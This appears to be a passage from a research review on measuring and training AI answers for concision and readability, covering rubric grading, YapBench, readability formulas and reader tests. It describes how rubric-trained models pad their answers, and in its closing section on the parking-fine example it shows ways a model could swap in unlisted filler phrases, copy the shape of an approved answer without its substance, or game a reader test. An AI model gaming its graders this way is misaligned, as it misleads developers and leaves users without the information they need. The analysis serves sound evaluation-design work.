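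A better grader did not solve the other problem, which was the rubrics themselves. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three strong models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric. When they judged without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. Their ratings on a seven-point scale changed as follows:

| Quality, judged without the rubric | Change after training |
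|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2 percent of the rubrics' weight, while those that reward it for being correct or leaving something out carried only 8.6 percent. Even in HealthBench, which doctors wrote, the shares were 76.1 and 22.5 percent. The imbalance is understandable because a drafter can list the facts an answer should include but not every way it could waste the reader's time. European privacy law similarly lists what a notice must contain but sets no maximum length.

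Mahmoud and colleagues point out that they haven't proved the imbalance caused the decline. Proving it would require changing the weights and training again. The judges that preferred the original model were themselves models, and nobody tested whether people found its answers more useful. But their explanation is very plausible, because the drop in conciseness is large and follows naturally from what the rubrics rewarded.

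Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce rubric gaming. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step. The researchers also compare the training grader with a stronger one every 20 steps to detect gaming. Dropout makes it harder to exploit any one criterion, but it can't penalize padding if the rubric has no criterion against it. *RubricArmor* (2026) makes a similar objection to methods that act only during training, and proposes repairing the rubric before training.

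### Counting unnecessary characters

For the simplest requests, a program can measure concision without a grader. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) introduced YapBench, 304 prompts for which a very short answer is enough. Sixty are unclear or almost empty messages, such as a row of smileys, where the model should just ask what the user wants. Another 126 are questions with one short factual answer, and 118 ask for a single line of code.

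The researchers wrote the shortest sufficient answer to each prompt and used it as a baseline:

Excess length = characters in the model's answer − characters in the baseline

An answer's excess is the number of characters it has beyond the baseline, or zero if it is shorter than the baseline. For "What is the largest planet in our solar system?", the baseline is "Jupiter," which has 7 characters. "Jupiter is the largest planet in our solar system." has 50, so its excess is 43. A model's overall score is the average of its median excesses in the three categories.

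| Model | Unclear messages | Short facts | One line of code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 | 51.2 |
| o3 | 96.5 | 47 | 109.5 | 84.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |

These four were among the ten briefest of the 76 models tested. The briefest was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already obsolete, so a model doesn't need to be very capable to be brief. Newer models tended to write more, but release date explained only about 4 percent of the variation in length.

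The category scores are more informative than the overall score. GPT-5.2's excess of 49.5 characters on factual questions is about the length a full sentence adds, which few users would mind. Its excess of 190 characters on unclear messages is harder to justify, because the model is probably guessing what the user meant. In its 2025 example about the capital of France, OpenAI approved a full-sentence answer, so an answer can follow the Model Spec and still have excess length on YapBench.

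YapBench doesn't check whether answers are correct. This is reasonable for comparing finished models, because Borisov and colleagues chose questions that almost any model can answer. But the measure would be a very poor training reward, since "Mars" and an empty reply both get zero, the best possible score. It also doesn't apply to a question about appealing a fine, because people would disagree about the shortest sufficient answer. The researchers plan to add tasks that need detail, so that the benchmark doesn't reward answers that are too short.

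### Readability formulas on AI-written text

Researchers who use AI to simplify texts still rely heavily on the readability formulas that insurance regulators adopted in the 1970s. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials* reviews 31 studies, all of which used a readability formula.

AI writing often scores as plainer than experts' writing on readability formulas, but not consistently. In *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Model Chatbots*, plain-language summaries of research averaged grade 15.1 when people wrote them, 10.9 when ChatGPT did and 9.7 when Claude did. *Not too long do read* (2025) found the opposite for very short summaries of scientific papers. On all seven formulas, the AI versions scored as harder to read than both the human versions and the original abstracts.

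Readability formulas also agree poorly with readers. Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared eight formulas with people's ratings of 60 summaries, some written by experts and some by GPT-3. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level, the most popular formula in this field, had a correlation of only 0.16 with the ratings. People rated one summary about a lung disease 4.05 out of 5 for ease of reading, while most formulas put it at college level or above. The name "acute respiratory distress syndrome" worsened the summary's scores, and the formulas did not account for the explanation that it is "a very serious lung disease."

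Language models did better as judges, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.56. Cachola and colleagues chose the best of three prompts using the same summaries on which they calculated these correlations, so the true figures may be a little lower. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) found the same advantage for methods based on language models across five datasets. But these studies measure agreement with ratings, and in the eye-tracking study of *Guardian* articles, language models also predicted reading effort poorly.

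A readability formula may still help a model write at a particular reading level. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* tested ways of matching answers about eye problems to the reading level of patients' questions. Giving the model scores from an external calculator worked better than asking it to judge the level itself. The advantage held when measured with several formulas, including one based on familiar words, but the study didn't establish that patients understood the answers.

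### Testing readers of AI text

Reader tests of AI-written text are much rarer. Google ran the largest, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025), which randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original texts, versions simplified by Gemini, or both. The 31 texts covered subjects including medicine, law and finance. Researchers wrote two multiple-choice questions about each original text before seeing the simplified version, so they couldn't choose questions that suited it.

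Readers of the original texts answered 44.3 percent of questions correctly, and readers of the simplified texts answered 48.2 percent. The gain was 14.6 percentage points for medical research articles but only 3.5 for legal texts. The gain was about the same whether or not people could look back at the text while answering.

This is good evidence that AI simplification helps, but readers of the simplified texts still got slightly more than half of the answers wrong. With five options per question, guessing would get 20 percent right. The EU's test for medicine leaflets requires about 80 percent correct answers on every question, although its participants answer aloud and can take their time.

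Smaller studies show why developers shouldn't rely on ratings instead. *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* reports a trial in which assessors rated the AI summaries as more readable than the human ones. But according to *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) found that readers understood AI summaries less well than human ones, even though they rated the two similarly.

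The *ReLay* experiment gave 50 people without medical training three summaries by experts and three by AI. Before reading each AI summary, they asked a chatbot at least three questions, and the AI used the conversation to tailor the summary to them. Their average comprehension score was 9.83 with the AI summaries and 9.03 with the experts', though 13 people did worse with the AI summaries.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that personalization may not explain the gain. Everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice could have helped, and the chatbot gave people extra time with the material. More important for training, people's ratings of the summaries had almost no correlation with how well they understood them. A reward model trained on those ratings would learn very little about comprehension.

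Models standing in for human readers seem to overestimate how easy documents are to understand. *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* compared four models, each playing a patient, with 99 people. All four overestimated how easily patients could get information from the summaries hospitals give them when they leave. On three of the summaries, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always reported finding facts that most people thought were unclear or missing.

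### Four ways to write "answer concisely"

Suppose a city accepts appeals against parking fines only through its website, within 14 days, and with a photo of the ticket. A user asks how to appeal, and a model writes two answers:

- **Answer A:** "You can appeal on the city's website."
- **Answer B:** "It's worth noting that you have 14 days to appeal. Use the city's website and attach a photo of your ticket."

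Answer A is short but leaves out two things the user needs. Answer B includes everything but starts with four words of padding. A developer could write the norm "answer concisely" in any of these forms:

- **Word limit:** use at most 15 words.
- **Banned phrases:** never write "Great question," "It's worth noting," "I hope this helps" or "Let me know if."
- **Ideal with paired examples:** give the user everything she needs to act on her request, and nothing else. The examples answer a question about renewing a library card. The approved one is "Take your card and proof of address to any branch before it expires." One rejected answer is "You can renew it at the library." The other adds a sentence praising libraries to the approved answer.
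- **Reader test:** show the answer to 20 people for 15 seconds, then ask where to appeal, by when, and what to attach. At least 16 people must get each question right.

| Form of the norm | Answer A | Answer B | Favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 7 words | 21 words | A |
| Banned phrases | 0 found | 1 found | A |
| Ideal with paired examples | 1 of 3 necessary facts, no padding | 3 of 3 facts, 4 words of padding | B |
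| Reader test | Contains the answer to 1 question | Contains the answers to all 3 | B |

A good answer can fit within the word limit. "Appeal on the city's website within 14 days and attach a photo of your ticket" has 15 words. But a model can meet the limit more easily by leaving out the photo or the deadline, and it will get the same score. The limit would also be far too short for a user who wanted a complete appeal letter.

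The model can avoid the listed phrases by starting Answer B with "Keep in mind that." The answer still has 21 words and the same amount of padding, but the program finds no match. If the developer adds the new phrase to the list, the model can use another one that isn't listed.

The ideal favors Answer B only if the grader treats a missing deadline as worse than a few wasted words. Neither answer fully complies, so under a cut-off like OpenAI's both might fail. A model could also learn to imitate the approved example without its substance:

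"Appeal on the city's website before the deadline and attach the required evidence."

This answer has 13 words, the same as the approved answer about the library card, so it meets the word limit. It also contains no banned phrase and mentions both the deadline and the evidence. A careless grader could easily give it full marks, since Mahmoud and colleagues found that graders often accept an answer that is just on the right topic. It would fail the reader test, because nobody could learn from it that the deadline is 14 days away or that the evidence is a photo.

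Whoever chooses the questions can game the reader test. If the only question is where to appeal, Answer A will probably pass. A developer that knows all three questions could also train the model to put the relevant facts in bold at the top and pad the rest of the page. Readers would still find those facts within 15 seconds, so the answer would pass even if it left out something the questions didn't cover, such as whether the user has to pay the fine while she waits for a decision.
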